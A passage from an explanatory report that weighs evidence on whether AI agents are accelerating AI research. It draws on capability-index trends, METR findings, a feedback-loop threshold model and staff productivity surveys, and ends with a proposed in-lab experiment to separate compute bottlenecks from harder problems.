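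Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes a larger experiment, in which 18 models made 153 runs of up to eight days on a version of the optimiser contest. Kirgis and colleagues list speed-run work by the same company in which agents beat its human baseline. This is consistent with METR's low figures, because an agent can beat a particular human result and still run out of ideas sooner than people who keep working.

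### Has capability growth accelerated?

Improvements in research matter to a forecast only if they lead to better AI systems. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many test results into one score. By Epoch AI's figures, the best score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year. The trend since September 2024 is about 14 points a year. Agents became far more common during this time, but the index kept rising at nearly the same rate.

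The technology writer Ramez Naam takes the sceptical view in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026) and also reads the results on OpenAI's real research tasks as flat. Timing supports his scepticism about AI labour. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the index began to grow about 90 per cent faster in April 2024, ten months before Anthropic released Claude Code. Coding agents weren't yet widely used, so they can't have caused the acceleration.

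But the index could look steady over a year even if agents were speeding up research. Suppose agents have made researchers four times as productive, researchers account for a third of research spending, and λ is 0.5. Research effort would then be 59 per cent higher, and algorithms would improve 26 per cent faster. If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, algorithms provide about 42 per cent of the growth in effective compute. The index would therefore rise only 11 per cent faster, by about 15.5 points a year instead of 14, which is too small a change to detect confidently in a year of data. If λ were 1, the index would rise by about 17.5 points a year, which should be easier to detect.

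METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models were rising at 1.9 times the earlier rate. This is consistent with the industry-wide trend, because one company can improve faster than the industry by catching up with its rivals.

### How strong the feedback would have to be

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI research could keep accelerating by itself, with no growth in staff, chips or other outside inputs. Better algorithms would make AI more capable, more capable AI would increase research effort, and the added effort would improve the algorithms again. This loop accelerates progress if

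r × (growth in research effort per index point) × (index points per unit of efficiency growth) > 1.

They take r to be about 1. For the last term they use the historical relationship between training compute and the Epoch index, in which the index rises 6.5 points for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of compute, or about 4.5 points for each doubling. The middle term must therefore be at least 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent.

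Suppose a laboratory doubles its algorithmic efficiency and its models gain 4.5 points. If each point raises research effort by about 15 per cent, the 4.5 points roughly double that effort. With an r of 1, this is just enough to keep efficiency growing at the same rate, even though ideas have become harder to find. If each point raises effort by more than about 15 per cent, growth speeds up.

To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released alongside Claude Code in February 2025, with Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Studies from the beginning of that period did not clearly show any gain from AI. In a later survey about Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model, the company's staff reported being about four times as productive. A fourfold gain spread over 16 points is 9 per cent per point, which is below the threshold.

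The 9 per cent is probably too high as an average, because people tend to overrate their own gains and research also needs chips. If researchers account for a third of research effort, a fourfold gain in their productivity raises total effort by only 59 per cent, or about 3 per cent per point. However, the latest points may be worth much more than the first ones. Some Anthropic staff reported a twelvefold gain to METR, which is more than the roughly tenfold gain needed to reach the threshold throughout the 16 points. But even if their self-ratings were accurate, the internal model they used may well score higher than Opus 4.8, which would spread the gain over more points.

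The threshold is also uncertain. If r were 0.7, each point would have to add about 22 per cent. With Ho and Whitfill's estimate of 1.89, it would have to add only 8 per cent, so the estimated 9 per cent would be just enough. The calculation also assumes that better algorithms raise the index as reliably as more training compute does. If many algorithms help only at larger scales, that assumption fails when the stock of chips stops growing. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is probably not yet strong enough, but that it is getting stronger.

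### Why more labour has not brought a matching speed-up

The evidence most directly supports diminishing returns. In the experiments with many agents, each doubling of the number of agents added less than the last, and in software development most of the extra code never led to more releases. But the agent experiments held the model fixed, while laboratories replace their models every few months. A better model can take over tasks that no number of copies of the old one could do, so these experiments don't show what will happen as AI improves.

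Delay could also hide a large effect. The developers He and colleagues studied needed about nine months of practice to double their output, and Claude led almost none of Anthropic's research as recently as February 2026. Models released by September contain little of the work that agents led during the summer. If delay is the main reason, the index should rise clearly above its trend during 2027. If it doesn't, this explanation will be much less convincing.

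Better measurement would probably narrow the apparent gap between added labour and results. Counts of code exaggerate the added research labour, and so do most self-ratings. METR's second trial has the opposite bias, but it concerns ordinary programming, and its central estimates are far below the fourfold and twelvefold gains that Anthropic's staff report. Agents may therefore have added much less research labour than the headline figures suggest.

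The remaining possibility is that AI labour has had a substantial effect, but research problems have become harder and offset it. With an r of 1, efficiency can triple every year only if research effort triples too. If people and chips provided 2.5-fold growth in effort a year, AI labour would have to add another 20 per cent to keep progress constant. A steady index would then be a sign that agents were helping, because progress would have slowed without them. Nobody outside the laboratories can check this, because the companies don't publish how fast their total research effort is growing.

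An experiment inside a laboratory could distinguish between these explanations. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experimental compute, using AI agents as a cheaper substitute for additional people. If teams with more agents made more progress only when they also got more compute, compute would be the bottleneck. If they made more progress with the same compute but the company's overall pace didn't change, harder problems would be the more likely explanation.
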